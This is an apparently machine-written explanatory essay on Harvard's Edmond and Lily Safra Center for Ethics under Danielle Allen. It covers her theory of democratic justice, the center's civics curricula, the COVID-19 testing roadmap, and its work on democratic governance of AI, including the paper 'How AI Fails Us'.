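# Harvard's Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Ethics under Danielle Allen, 2015 to 2023, and its turn to democracy

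## Why an ethics center made democracy its subject

The Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Ethics is a university-wide center for research and teaching at Harvard. Its faculty and fellows work on practical ethics, meaning moral questions that arise in professions, institutions and public policy, such as when a legislator may keep a secret or how a health system should spend a limited budget. The political theorist Danielle Allen directed the center from July 2015 to June 2023, and in those years democracy became the main subject of its public program.

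Harvard's president Derek Bok and the political theorist Dennis Thompson launched the center in 1986 as the Program on Ethics in the Professions, according to the Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics' *Center for Ethics Timeline*. Thompson concentrated on the professional schools. In 2004 the center took the name of the banker Edmond J. Safra after a large gift from his foundation. It added his widow Lily Safra's name only late in Allen's term.

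Before Allen arrived, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who became director in 2009, had already put much of the center's effort into one problem, which he called institutional corruption. The working definition in Harvard Magazine's *Investigating "Institutional Corruption"* is an "economy of influence" that weakens either the public's trust in an institution or the institution's ability to achieve its purpose. This can happen without bribery, as when a medical program accepts drug-company money and becomes less trustworthy, though it may have broken no rule. Lessig set up a five-year laboratory to study such cases, and its fellows examined matters like the financial ties between drug makers and psychiatric treatment boards. He also redefined the faculty fellowships as research fellowships organized around the laboratory, while the graduate fellowships continued as before.

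Harvard announced Allen's appointment in December 2014. She came from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and held doctorates in classics and in government. Her books on punishment in democratic Athens, citizenship after school desegregation and equality in the Declaration of Independence had already shown her interest in democracy. *Danielle Allen named to Harvard posts*, in the university's own Harvard Gazette, described her job as encouraging teaching and research on ethical issues "in public and professional life." The center's timeline describes the mandate more specifically, as joining Thompson's concern with the professional schools to Lessig's concern with the wider world. The emphasis on democracy came from Allen, since a director who cared mainly about medicine or climate change could have met that mandate just as well.

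### Why political equality belongs to justice

Allen's reasons were partly personal. In a 2023 Harvard Gazette interview, *Danielle Allen thinks our democracy needs renovation*, she described a grandfather who helped found one of the first NAACP chapters in northern Florida and a great-grandmother who led the League of Women Voters in Michigan. In her own generation of the family, Allen became a Harvard professor but lost cousins to drugs and homicide. She wanted to know what it would take for democracy to give people a foundation for living well.

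In *Justice by Means of Democracy*, Allen (2023) begins her theory by defining justice as whatever forms of human interaction and social organization people need to flourish. She believes that different kinds of life suit different people, but that people share a need to chart their own course, which she calls autonomy.

Allen's next premise is that laws, customs, social norms and the rules of organizations constrain everyone, including people whom the government mostly leaves alone. Private freedom is therefore only part of autonomy. The rest, which Allen calls public autonomy, comes from helping to make those constraints. She considers this participation meaningful only where people have genuine and equally shared opportunities for influence. This is political equality, the equal standing of citizens in making the decisions that bind them all. Allen holds that only democracy can provide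 it, and concludes that only a democracy can be fully just.

Philosophers call freedoms from interference, such as freedom of religion, negative liberties, and freedoms to take part in government, such as the right to vote, positive liberties. Allen wants both to be "non-sacrificeable." She accepts that a society may face a tragic dilemma in which it cannot protect everything, but she objects to deciding in advance which liberties to give up. In her view, decision-makers must first look for an arrangement that protects both kinds, and may weigh one against the other, case by case, only if they can find none. She does not give material welfare automatic priority either. If a benefit for the poor leaves its recipients dependent and politically weaker, Allen would look for another way to meet the same need.

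She also argues that the two kinds of liberty support each other. Religious dissenters in seventeenth-century England claimed a right to gather both to worship and to challenge the monarch's authority. A government that bans meetings to prevent organized opposition takes away both freedoms.

Allen's main opponent is John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) shaped much of the English-language debate about justice. Rawls asked which principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance," without knowing their own wealth, race, sex or religion. He put equal basic liberties first, followed by fair equality of opportunity and the "difference principle," which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. He counted political liberty among the basic liberties, and later wrote that the political and the private liberties have equal weight.

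Allen thinks Rawls did not keep to this, and her evidence is what he wrote about societies that fall short of the ideal. There he allowed that historical circumstances might justify less political liberty, though never the loss of liberty of conscience. In a revised edition he added that a society unable to establish all the freedoms should realize "the more central ones" first, and Allen takes these to be the private ones. She concedes that this is "a tiny moment in Rawls's vast corpus." Rawls also accepted unequal liberty only where it was needed to reach a condition in which everyone could enjoy equal freedom, which gives his defenders a reply. But Allen is right that the order in which liberties are given up matters most under bad conditions, because that is when actual governments decide which ones to give up. In a review of *Justice by Means of Democracy*, John Davenport (2024) points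 to similar earlier arguments by Jürgen Habermas and Elizabeth Anderson.

Allen's second charge is that policy makers who borrowed from Rawls applied his difference principle to income and wealth and combined it with the economist's aim of maximizing growth. They made a habit of growing the economy and redistributing some of the gains without asking who held power. Allen blames this habit for experts' surprise at the Brexit vote and the election of Donald Trump. In the book's opening chapters, she supports this big causal claim with a history of ideas, not evidence about voters.

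### Is democracy worth having only for its results?

If democracy is a tool for securing speech, faith, property and income, then people whose wise and honest ruler protected all of these would lack nothing that matters. Rawls attributed a version of this view to classical liberalism, which held that anyone forced to choose should prefer a good sovereign who upheld the rule of law and the private liberties to political liberty without them. Allen described the same position in the 2023 interview as trust in "benevolent public servants."

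Her first reply is that no state can stay neutral among ways of life. It has to decide about vaccine mandates, marriage, abortion and war, and its decisions look neutral mainly to people who share the culture of those in charge. Everyone else needs a share of power to keep other people's choices from crowding out their own. This should trouble even someone who cares only about results.

The other reply is that sharing in power is good in itself. Allen draws on W. E. B. Du Bois, who wrote that Black Americans needed the ballot "in sheer self-defense" against a second slavery. In her reading, voting protects people from domination and is also part of being free from it.

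This second reply depends on Allen's picture of flourishing, which critics have challenged. Clarissa Hayward (2023), in another review of *Justice by Means of Democracy*, imagines a believer who gives up politics for a religious purpose. She also mentions people in her own family who find politics so taxing that taking part makes their lives worse. Allen can answer that her standard is an equal opportunity for influence, which people who stay home still have. Davenport asks whether citizens may then hand most of their share of power to others, provided that the combined effect does not let one group dominate another. If they may, then a citizen's standing is valuable in itself and political activity is optional. That position is easier to defend, but it is weaker than some of Allen's claims, such as that people tend to grow morally by taking part.

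### What power-sharing liberalism adds

Allen calls the resulting view power-sharing liberalism. On this view, a just society must protect people's share in political power as firmly as their private rights. She extends it beyond government because protecting a private liberty can undermine political equality. People who are free to choose their company tend to choose others like themselves. The groups they form pass opportunities around among their own members, often without ill will toward outsiders, and over time one group can end up controlling another.

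Allen's remedy is a principle she calls "difference without domination." Domination, a concept she takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, means living under someone else's power to interfere at will, even if that person never uses it. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Nora's husband lets her do nearly anything she likes, but he still dominates her because he could stop her. Allen wants lawmakers to keep examining the patterns that free choices produce in politics, the economy and social life, and to rewrite the rules where a pattern supports domination. Under her principle, power belongs to individuals, which she contrasts with Lebanon, where religious groups divide power among themselves.

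Allen illustrates this with rental housing. The US Fair Housing Act forbids landlords to discriminate among tenants but exempts owners who live in a building of four or fewer units. Lawyers name the exemption after "Mrs. Murphy", who in Allen's example is an Irish American legally renting only to other Irish Americans. As Allen reads it, the law protects Mrs. Murphy's freedom of association up to the scale at which such choices, added together, would start to create systematic domination. Defenders of Jim Crow, the legal segregation of the American South, also appealed to freedom of association, and their system shut Black Americans out of power. Rawls answered that segregation violated the equal liberty of the people it excluded. Allen agrees but finds the answer incomplete, since even an equal right to choose one's company is a right to discriminate, and the effects can accumulate.

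Allen acknowledges that the legislators who set the limit at four units did not have her principle in mind. The principle does not yield that number either. On her reasoning, a town where most rental housing is in small owner-occupied buildings might need a stricter rule, and someone would have to notice that need. She relies largely on healthy legislatures for such work. *Justice by Means of the Administrative State*, an essay in the *Michigan Law Review*, dismisses that as an unlikely hope and argues that regulatory agencies are better placed to do it.

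### From the theory to the program

The theory in the book developed alongside the center's program. The book appeared in Allen's last year as director, too late for the program to have been based on it, but its ideas were older. She had drawn her account of political equality from her 2014 book on the Declaration of Independence, and *Difference without Domination* (Allen and Somanathan 2020) included a chapter titled "A New Theory of Justice."

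Allen's theme for the center's fellowships in 2015-16 and 2016-17 was "Diversity, Justice, and Democracy." In its call for applications for 2016-17, the center said the purpose was to find fair and just forms of democratic life "in conditions of significant demographic diversity." This is close to the book's claim that a diverse society exposes the weakness of government by well-meaning guardians.

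In 2017-18 the theme became "Political Economy and Justice." Allen wrote in the center's *Report on Activities 2017-18* that many people sensed a connection between economic and political problems, which tied the new theme closely to democracy "as both a theoretical and practical question." She wanted sustained conversation across disciplines and ideologies. The book later put the same thought in philosophical terms, arguing that economists have been answering questions that political philosophers set for them and that better answers will require different questions.

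Allen took the idea of organizing a year around a theme from Lessig, as the 2017-18 report acknowledges, but she applied it less strictly. Most fellows-in-residence, the visiting scholars, were to work on the theme, but the center kept some places open for work on any issue in ethics. The graduate fellowships had no theme. Their call for applications still asked for dissertations on practical ethics in fields such as medicine, business, law and architecture, which had been Thompson's focus.

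The mission statement changed too. In the 2017-18 report, the center "seeks to advance teaching and research on ethical issues in public life." The version in the center's *2022-2023 Annual Report* keeps teaching and research and adds the aims of fostering "sound norms of ethical reasoning and civic discussion" and sharing the center's work in the public interest. In her farewell letter, Allen traces the rewriting to a strategic planning process "early on," although the report on her third year still used the older wording. The phrase "civic discussion" commits the center only to improving how citizens argue with one another, which a reader could endorse without accepting any of Allen's theory of justice.

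### How much of a turn it was

When Allen became director in 2015, she was the second theorist of democracy to lead the center, after Thompson. His book with Amy Gutmann, *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), is one of the best-known defenses of the idea that citizens and officials owe one another reasons for the laws they impose. Eric Beerbohm, who succeeded Allen, also works on democracy, so Lessig, a lawyer, is the only one of the four directors from outside the field. But Allen made democracy part of the program, whose declared subject under Thompson had been the professions.

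The fellows' research changed less than the themes suggest. Several 2017-18 fellows had projects that fit the themes. Hayward, the later reviewer, was writing a book on how the people can really rule, Andrew March was finishing one on popular sovereignty in modern Islamic thought, and Julie Rose was asking whether a society may stop pursuing economic growth. But that year Brendan de Kenessey also worked on what it means for people to act together, and Noel Dominguez argued against the principle that people can only be obliged to do what they are able to do. The graduate seminar's leaders found no cluster of topics that year.

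Five years later the fellows' topics were at least as varied. The center profiled thirteen fellows-in-residence and graduate fellows at length for 2022-23, and perhaps four had projects centered on democracy or political power. Michael Hannon was writing on voter ignorance and the role of experts, Yunhyae Kim on democratic theory, Joel Martinsson on the dilemmas of Swedish parliamentarians, and Dimitrios Halikias on impersonal forms of political and economic control. Among the others, Elizabeth Chloe Romanis was working on the law and ethics of artificial placentas, Robert Hughes on exploitation that the exploited person consents to, and Britta Clark on obligations to later generations in climate policy. David O'Brien spent the year on why unequal distribution is morally troubling, the kind of question that Allen treats as secondary in her book.

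This rough sort of two cohorts cannot show whether the share of work on democracy rose without the fellows' lists from before 2015. But it is evidence against the idea that Allen turned the center's scholars into students of democracy. Her influence is easier to see in what she built alongside the fellowships, especially the Democratic Knowledge Project, which develops civics teaching for schools, and the Justice, Health and Democracy Impact Initiative, which turns ethical research into policy advice.

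## Civic education and ethical advice on public policy

Allen founded the Democratic Knowledge Project (DKP) at the center. It designs civics lessons for schools, trains teachers to use them and develops ways to measure what pupils learn. This work is linked to Allen's theory of democracy because an equal chance to influence decisions does little for people who never learned how to use it.

In May 2018 Allen and Peter Levine, who studies civic education at Tufts University, brought 94 people from universities, schools, technology and public service together for two days. The Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics hoped the meeting would help set off a "policy cascade," with one state after another restoring its civics requirements. Massachusetts adopted a new framework for civics the next month. Many participants had already been working for that change, so the meeting probably contributed little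 to it. The meeting did convince the center that it should do more civics work of its own.

### A year of civics for eighth graders

The new Massachusetts rules called for a full year of civics in eighth grade, and schools needed a curriculum. In 2019 the DKP began writing a course with the Cambridge Public Schools. According to the Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics' *Annual Report 2020-2021*, the course, "Civic Engagement in Our Democracy," has six units and 150 lessons, with assessments. Over the next two years, more than 30 educators in 13 other districts joined the work, and over 2,000 pupils took part in the trials.

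One type of exercise starts with a list or a set of cards naming values. Pupils work out what each value means and add any they think are missing. They then look at how values affect the choices people make as community members and citizens. For instance, a teacher could ask a pupil who cares about both honesty and loyalty what to do when a friend breaks a rule. The exercise does not prescribe values, which fits Allen's belief that different kinds of life suit different people.

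The best outside evidence for the course is a state review. The Massachusetts education department hired the Rennie Center, an education research organization, which recruited nine experienced civics teachers to rate materials on four criteria: meaningful tasks, culturally responsive teaching, support for all students and usability. Of nearly 100 sets of materials, only four core civics curricula met the department's expectations, and of those, only the DKP's satisfied three of the four criteria.

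That is a good result, but the teachers were rating the lessons, which doesn't show what pupils learned. The DKP has a research team that evaluates the course, but the center's annual reports for 2020-21, 2022-23 and 2023-24 include no test scores and no comparison with pupils who took a different course. The evidence from pupils is a single quotation in the *Annual Report 2023-2024*, from a student who wrote, "I feel like I understand the world more because of this class."

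The DKP's reach is better documented. By the time it left the center in 2023-24, it had worked with over 30 local education agencies and nearly 100 educators in Massachusetts. It had a staff of ten and had raised over $14 million in five years from government agencies, foundations and private donors. The money paid for all of the project's work, not only the eighth-grade course. In 2022-23 the DKP put the course online for anyone to use.

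### A framework for the whole country

The DKP was also one of the lead organizations behind Educating for American Democracy, which in 2021 released a national Roadmap for teaching history and civics. The National Endowment for the Humanities and the US Department of Education initially sponsored the project, and hundreds of historians, political scientists and educators with differing political views contributed. The Roadmap combines history and civics under seven themes, each with questions for pupils to consider between kindergarten and the end of high school. Using questions was a sensible choice for a group this divided, because people can agree that a question matters even when they disagree about the answer.

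Stanley Kurtz, a conservative critic of civics reform, argued in 2021 that the Roadmap would bring political activism into schoolwork and push states toward a common national curriculum. The Roadmap says it is neither a national curriculum nor a set of standards, and it leaves the choice of content to states and districts. This answers the charge about a national curriculum better than the one about activism, because teachers and districts with that freedom could still turn a lesson on civic participation into activism.

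In 2022-23 the Harvard team gave $600,000 to five organizations for projects in elementary schools that follow the Roadmap.

### From school to college and work

Allen wanted ethics and civics teaching to continue after high school. She was the founding director of the center's Design Studio, which brought the Democratic Knowledge Project together with projects for colleges and professions. Meira Levinson, a Harvard education scholar, took over as the studio's faculty director in 2021.

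The college work had started earlier, in 2017-18, when the center began paying advanced graduate students, called Ethics Pedagogy Fellows, to help professors build courses. Their main task that year was to redesign a popular course by the philosopher Christopher Robichaud, "Ignorance, Lies, Hogwash and Humbug." Other members of the Studio worked with professionals. Levinson's EdEthics project produces case studies about moral dilemmas in schools, in the hope of creating a field like bioethics for educators. The Scientific Citizenship Initiative places science graduate students in the Massachusetts State House and in community organizations. Embedded EthiCS adds ethics lessons to computer science courses.

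The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics's 2022-23 report gives some evidence that these projects were connected by more than a shared name. Members met monthly and tried out one another's methods. Several found they were using versions of the values exercise, with learners from eighth graders to working teachers, and the group began to pool these versions into a common resource. The DKP brought the group its plans for releasing the eighth-grade course, and the Studio's assessment scientist, David Kidd, shared ways of measuring learning. Members also applied for grants together and raised nearly $5 million that year.

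The Studio's most concrete research finding came from the National Ethics Project, which the center runs with Stanford and other universities. By 2021 its researchers had examined 1,829 of the 1,940 American institutions that award bachelor's degrees. About 70 percent of the schools in their sample did not explicitly require ethics in general education.

To find out where colleges teach ethics, the team first searched course catalogs for over 300 terms. This missed courses that deal with moral questions without using words like "ethics." The researchers then applied word2vec, software that learns which words tend to appear near each other, to almost 63,000 course descriptions. The resulting tool scores a description by how close its language is to the language of ethics. Its scores correlated moderately with those from the term search, and it found courses that the search had missed. Because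 the scores are based only on descriptions, they don't measure how well a professor teaches the subject.

### From drug diversion to pandemic policy

The center's other practical arm, the Justice, Health and Democracy Impact Initiative (JHD), began as a much narrower project on drug policy that aimed to send nonviolent drug offenders to addiction services instead of through the criminal courts. Harvard scholars of law, health and criminal justice worked with people trying to change local practice. In 2017-18, with Ford Foundation money, they began evaluating a Massachusetts program in which the police did not arrest such offenders. The center later credited this work with producing policy models suited to local conditions, but its annual reports include no figures for arrests or recovery.

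Sources give different starting dates for JHD because the name covers more than one effort. The drug project began before 2017-18, since the center's report for that year describes it as continuing. The COVID-19 work began in spring 2020 as the COVID-19 Rapid Response Impact Initiative, which the center later counted as part of JHD's history. The larger JHD, a partnership with the think tank New America and Brown University's School of Public Health, dates from 2020-21. The Edmond J. Safra Foundation paid for much of it.

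The Rapid Response began as a series of white papers by some 40 thinkers on justice, values and civil liberties, as the Harvard Gazette's *Keeping ethics alive during the pandemic* (2020) reported. It eventually produced 23 white papers and three policy roadmaps, according to the Edmond J. Safra Foundation's *Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Ethics, Harvard University* (2022). One of these briefly drew the center into a national argument.

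### The plan to replace stay-at-home orders

On April 20, 2020, with much of the country under stay-at-home orders, *Roadmap to Pandemic Resilience* (Allen, Block and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to end the orders without letting the virus spread. The National Review, a conservative magazine, noted that the authors came from across the political spectrum. They included Julius Krein, editor of the journal *American Affairs*, the libertarian economist Alex Tabarrok and Anne-Marie Slaughter, the head of New America. None of the 22 authors was an epidemiologist, but they thanked several for advice, including Marc Lipsitch of Harvard.

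The plan had three parts: test people for the virus, trace the contacts of anyone infected, and isolate those who test positive while protecting their jobs and providing food and health care. Allen and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

- **Broad quarantine** tests people with symptoms or likely exposure, and sends their healthy-looking contacts into quarantine without a test.
- **Targeted isolation** tests those contacts too, repeatedly if necessary, so that only people who have the virus must stay home.
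- **Universal testing** adds routine tests through employers, schools and benefit programs.

They thought broad quarantine would confine many uninfected people and would fail without continued social distancing, because 20 to 40 percent of infected people showed no symptoms. They therefore chose targeted isolation and kept universal testing as a backup.

The Roadmap's targets were 5 million tests a day by early June and 20 million by late July. Allen told FactCheck.org, for *How Many COVID-19 Tests Are ‘Needed’ to Reopen?* (2020), that the group worked backward from a goal of having each infected person infect only 0.75 others on average. At that rate, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. By the Roadmap's estimate, this would take about 20 tests a day for every infected person if tracing was very good. A group of 100 million people with one infection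 per thousand has 100,000 infections and would therefore need 2 million tests a day. That was the target for essential workers, and the target for the full workforce was 5 million. If tracing worked only moderately well, the need rose to 20 million. Without useful tracing, controlling the virus among essential workers alone would require testing all of them about twice a week, or 36 million tests a day.

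The pace of reopening would depend on the supply of tests. Essential workers, about 40 percent of the workforce, would come first. Others would follow in stages, with schools and people who could work from home returning last, by August if all went well. Before each stage, cases had to be falling, and hospitals and testing programs needed enough capacity.

The ethical argument was that the country did not have to choose between health, liberty and the economy. A stay-at-home order confines everyone indefinitely, while testing makes it possible to confine only infected people, and only until they recover. By the paper's estimate, the program would cost $50 to $300 billion over two years, against $100 to $350 billion for every month of shutdown. Even at the highest estimate, the program would cost no more than three months of shutdown at the lowest. The argument has the same structure as Allen's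 theory of justice, in which one looks for a policy that protects every important liberty before deciding which to give up. But the argument held only if testing could replace stay-at-home orders. In the announcement, Harvard University's *First bipartisan roadmap for mobilizing the economy*, Allen called the plan "the only approach to BOTH contain the virus and ramp back up" to economic life, which was a very strong claim given that the country did not have the tests the plan needed.

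### Could it be done, and at what cost to privacy?

In the week ending April 26, American laboratories ran about 217,000 tests a day. The Roadmap called for more than twenty times as many within about six weeks. Brett Giroir, the federal official in charge of testing, said there was "absolutely no way on Earth" to do 5 million a day (Hennigan, 2020, *Trump Says U.S. Will Run 5 Million Daily Virus Tests 'Very Soon'*). He called the target "an Ivory Tower, unreasonable benchmark." Hours later, President Trump said the country would reach it "very soon," and the next day he denied having said so.

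Other experts proposed very different numbers. The Harvard Global Health Institute raised its proposed minimum from 500,000 tests a day to 900,000. The economist Paul Romer wanted 25 million and later 35 million. The Rockefeller Foundation, which supported the Roadmap, suggested in its own plan only about 430,000 a day by mid-June, growing tenfold over the following six months. Much of the disagreement came from different goals. The institute was calculating the bare minimum needed to find outbreaks, Romer wanted to test everyone regularly, and Allen's group wanted to make stay-at-home orders unnecessary. In early May, less than three weeks after her group set its target of 20 million, Allen said further modeling suggested 5 million might be enough.

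The 5 million target also depended on excellent contact tracing, which may have been the weaker assumption. Lipsitch, one of the epidemiologists thanked in the paper, told reporters that tracing would be "very challenging with an ongoing epidemic." South Korea had managed it with laws that let the government monitor phones and credit cards, but the United States had no such laws.

The privacy objection predated the Roadmap. In early April the journalist Ezra Klein reviewed several reopening plans for Vox, including the center's. In a passage quoted in The Daily Parker's *How does this end* (2020), Klein wrote that the alternatives to ruinous social distancing were "a digital surveillance state of shocking size and scope" or mass testing on an even more shocking scale. Allen's group wanted tracing apps to be voluntary and open to inspection, and wanted a ban on commercial use of the data.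 They also argued that certificates of immunity would be acceptable only if everyone else could get the same freedom of movement from a recent negative test, because otherwise people would have had an advantage from having caught the disease.

The backup plan was harder to defend on these grounds. It was modeled on workplace drug testing. Employers, schools and public assistance programs could require tests, the state could order them to do so, and people would carry a record that these institutions could read. Under the plan, a positive test would bring medical care and job protection, and penalties for not testing would fall on the institutions. But a worker who refused might still have been unable to return to work. The plan was less restrictive than a general stay-at-home order but more coercive than its language about voluntary apps suggests.

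### What governments did

The United States fell far short of the targets. In May, Giroir forecast 40 to 50 million tests a month by September, or up to about 1.7 million a day, according to PBS NewsHour's *U.S. virus 'testing czar' says up to 50 million tests* (2020). Michigan Public (2020) reported just over 700,000 tests a day in mid-July, about a seventh of the Roadmap's goal for early June. The shortfall does not settle whether the goal was achievable. Allen's group had asked for a Pandemic Testing Board, modeled on the War Production Board of the Second World War, to coordinate laboratories and manufacturers that were each waiting for the others to expand, but the Trump administration preferred to rely mostly on commercial suppliers. The first deadline was probably unrealistic under any policy, however, since a new board would have had only weeks to meet it.

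In 2021 the Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics wrote that governments had adopted its recommendations "at every level," and listed the US Conference of Mayors, the National Governors' Association, both houses of Congress and two federal departments. It named no law, order or regulation. The mayors' and governors' groups are associations that can recommend policies but not enact them.

An executive order that the center's report did not mention is better evidence of the Roadmap's influence. On January 21, 2021, his second day in office, President Biden created a COVID-19 Pandemic Testing Board. The Roadmap had used the same name, and Biden's campaign had also compared the idea to the War Production Board. The idea therefore probably came from Allen's group, though the order does not credit them. Biden's board consisted of federal officials, while the Roadmap had proposed including leaders from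 business, labor and universities as well. The Roadmap also clearly affected the public debate. FactCheck.org judged that its 5 million figure had received perhaps more attention than any other estimate.

The center's work on schools had a more modest but clearer result. In 2021 a task force worked out who in a school district should carry out each part of the federal government's advice on preventing infection in schools. The US Department of Education included the task force's materials in an online collection of recommended practices, which made them easy for schools to find but did not require anyone to follow them.

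### Working with cities

Experts, mostly at universities, think tanks and technology companies, wrote the Roadmap in a hurry to advise governments. This was somewhat at odds with Allen's distrust of government by well-meaning experts. After 2020, JHD placed more emphasis on working with local officials and the people their policies affect.

The clearest example is JHD's work on emergency calls, where several American cities have tried sending health or social workers instead of the police to people in crisis. JHD helped Dayton, Madison and Oakland design such programs, with participation as a design principle and racial equity in health as a goal. It also set up a group in which local officials could learn from one another. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, substantially funded research on the programs. The center's reports cover the designs and partnerships but not whether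 arrests or injuries fell.

JHD's economic project looked for ways to judge an economy by more than its output. Its staff cataloged the measures of well-being that governments use to supplement or replace gross domestic product, and joined a US Census Bureau program that brings together technologists, federal agencies and local communities to build digital tools. Another group worked on genetics, where researchers often treat race as if it were a biological category. It proposed a stable definition of genetic ancestry in *Science*, then wrote guidance on when scientists should use the concept.

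A project on immigration detention joined JHD as Allen was leaving. Katherine Peeler, a pediatrician at Harvard Medical School, worked with Harvard's immigration law clinic and Physicians for Human Rights to study solitary confinement. They interviewed people who had been detained and analyzed government records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Their report, *Endless Nightmare*, described widespread misuse of solitary confinement and received national press coverage. The team later met with immigration officials and testified before Congress. The center credits the team with contributing to a bill to end the practice.

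## Democratic governance of new technology

The center put technology on its agenda several years before JHD took it up. In its 2017-18 report, the center noted "burgeoning interest" in ethics and technology among its members and planned lectures and workshops on the theme for 2019-20. It also invited several professors whose work or teaching dealt with technological and biomedical innovation to join its faculty committee. The philosopher Alison Simmons, who had recently helped start a program to teach ethics in Harvard's computer science courses, also joined the committee.

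### Ethics lessons for programmers

Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist, recruited Simmons in spring 2017, and they founded the program, Embedded EthiCS, according to the Harvard Gazette (2020). Grosz had been teaching a course on ethics in computing, and in the course's second year 140 students competed for 30 places, as Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, reported. Her colleagues saw the value of such teaching but did not know enough ethics to do it themselves, so Grosz and Simmons paired them with philosophy graduate students. The graduate students go through a course's material with the professor and design an ethics module to fit it.

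The program's founding paper, *Embedded EthiCS* (2018), explains why the program did not simply add an ethics course. The aim was to "habituate" students to thinking about ethics by having them do it repeatedly, in many areas of computing. In a module for a computer security course, for instance, students discussed whether a company responding to a hacker may booby-trap its own data to destroy the attacker's machine, or hack the attacker to recover what was stolen (Harvard Gazette, 2025).

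The Harvard Crimson reported that the program grew from four courses in 2017 to twelve in 2019, and that it typically takes up one lecture per semester in each course. One lecture is unlikely to form a habit, so the method depends on students meeting these modules in course after course. At first, Grosz and Simmons had to work hard to persuade computer scientists to make room for philosophy, but faculty demand rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared.

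Embedded EthiCS is a joint project of the computer science and philosophy departments and was not created by the center. The center made it an affiliate of its Design Studio, which gave the program's staff regular contact with people teaching ethics in other settings. In 2022-23 Embedded EthiCS held the first of a planned series of annual conferences on research and teaching in technology ethics with MIT and Northeastern University. Allen wrote that year that universities "all over the country" had copied the program.

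### The argument of "How AI Fails Us"

Embedded EthiCS teaches future engineers to ask whether they should build something, while Allen's own work on technology was more about who gets to decide. In December 2021 she and six co-authors, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and Microsoft's Glen Weyl, published *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) through JHD and Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. They criticized a goal they believed the leading AI companies shared, which was to build machines that work independently and outperform people at most tasks. They did not object to the underlying techniques, such as neural networks, which they thought were useful in the right hands.

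Siddarth and colleagues' first premise is that competing with people is a bad goal for AI. Developers often measure progress by whether a machine matches human performance, which steers them toward replacing workers even where a tool that helped workers would be worth more. They cite Acemoglu's research with Pascual Restrepo on American jobs. Technology removes some of workers' tasks and creates new ones. These effects roughly balanced between 1947 and 1987, but afterward technology removed more tasks than it created. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50 to 70 percent of the rise in wage inequality to automation. Siddarth and colleagues acknowledge that this automation used older robotics, not modern AI, so the evidence supports their premise only by analogy. They offer AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a better model. Computers were already better than people at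 this task, and the predictions help medical researchers do their own work.

They also argue that autonomy rests on a mistaken idea of intelligence. People solve hard problems with the help of language, institutions and shared memory, and early humans improved their tools very slowly when they lacked ways of passing on knowledge. A machine that pursues a goal on its own is also more exposed to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone optimizes for it. Social media companies, for example, helped to spread outrage by optimizing for clicks and engagement, which are poor measures of user satisfaction. A system with a limited job and regular human correction is less likely to fail in this way.

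The last premise is that the pursuit of autonomous machines concentrates power. If the machine is supposed to do everything itself, money goes into the machine and very few people direct it. By the paper's account, Microsoft put $1 billion in one year into developing the language model GPT-3 through OpenAI, which had about 150 employees. The paper compares this with Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, which had a similar ratio of investment to staff. In the paper's view, such small groups will fail as central planners did, because they cannot take in what people elsewhere know, and will impose their own values on everyone else.

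The comparison with Gosplan is weaker than it looks, because Gosplan could set targets for a whole economy, while OpenAI had to find customers and obey laws it did not write. But the worry about a few people making decisions for many others does not depend on the comparison.

The paper's alternative is plurality, the view that intelligence is diverse and social and that technology should therefore help different people cooperate, not replace or centralize their judgment. This would mean designing tools to assist workers, giving communities a say in models built from their data and a share of the profits from those models, and making companies report how their products shift wealth and power. The authors cite as examples Wikipedia and eBird, which has collected over a billion bird records from volunteers. They admit that they have no measure of the total value of such projects.

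### Which parts have held up

The paper made several forecasts about what AI would be able to do. It expressed doubt that general intelligence was a meaningful goal, and predicted that systems that work with people would be more effective than autonomous ones for most ambitious purposes. It also objected to automating tasks at which computers seemed unlikely to beat people soon.

These forecasts look poor in late 2026. General-purpose models now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. In the paper's defense, these models learned from an enormous body of human writing, so their intelligence can be called social in origin. But the paper predicted that the advantage would lie with systems that keep working with people.

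The argument about power in "How AI Fails Us" still holds, and may even be stronger now that autonomous AI works. A few companies control something that others increasingly need, and workers whom it can replace have less bargaining power. "How AI Fails Us" also addressed the usual remedy, in which governments tax the gains and pay everyone an income. It questioned whether such promises were credible while AI companies did so little to share power. Under Allen's power-sharing liberalism, even a comfortable income would not be enough, because the people receiving it would still have no say in the decisions that shaped their lives.

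### A network with two questions

In 2022-23 Allen launched the GETTING-Plurality research network at the center, within JHD, to pursue these ideas. The name stands for Governance of Emerging Technology and Technology Innovations for Next-Generation Governance through Plurality. Philosophers, social scientists, computer scientists, lawyers and technologists joined, among them Weyl, the security expert Bruce Schneier, the political scientist Allison Stanger and the technology policy specialist Shlomit Wagman. The network's stated aim was to learn how to guide technology in support of democracy, "collective intelligence, and other public goods."

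One of the two questions in the long name is how democracies should govern technology. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that helps judges decide on bail. If developers train it on racially biased records, it may repeat the bias, and a regulator can look for that by examining the software. But judges may also hand over more and more of their own judgment to it, which could weaken the courts even if every prediction were fair. To detect this, a regulator has to study the courts as well as the software.

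The other question is how technology can improve democratic government. The network's favorite example is Taiwan, where activists built online platforms for finding agreement on public issues. The government adopted their methods and made one of the activists, Audrey Tang, its digital minister. More than half of Taiwan's 24 million people had used the platforms by 2021, according to Siddarth and colleagues. That figure doesn't show how often users' views changed a law.

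The center's announcement, *Announcing New Research Network on the Governance of Emerging Technologies through Plurality*, set out four areas of focus:

- the ethics and governance of generative foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT
- digital tools for sharing ownership and control fairly
- ways for American agencies, international bodies and global regulators to use technology and to govern it
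- new methods of public deliberation

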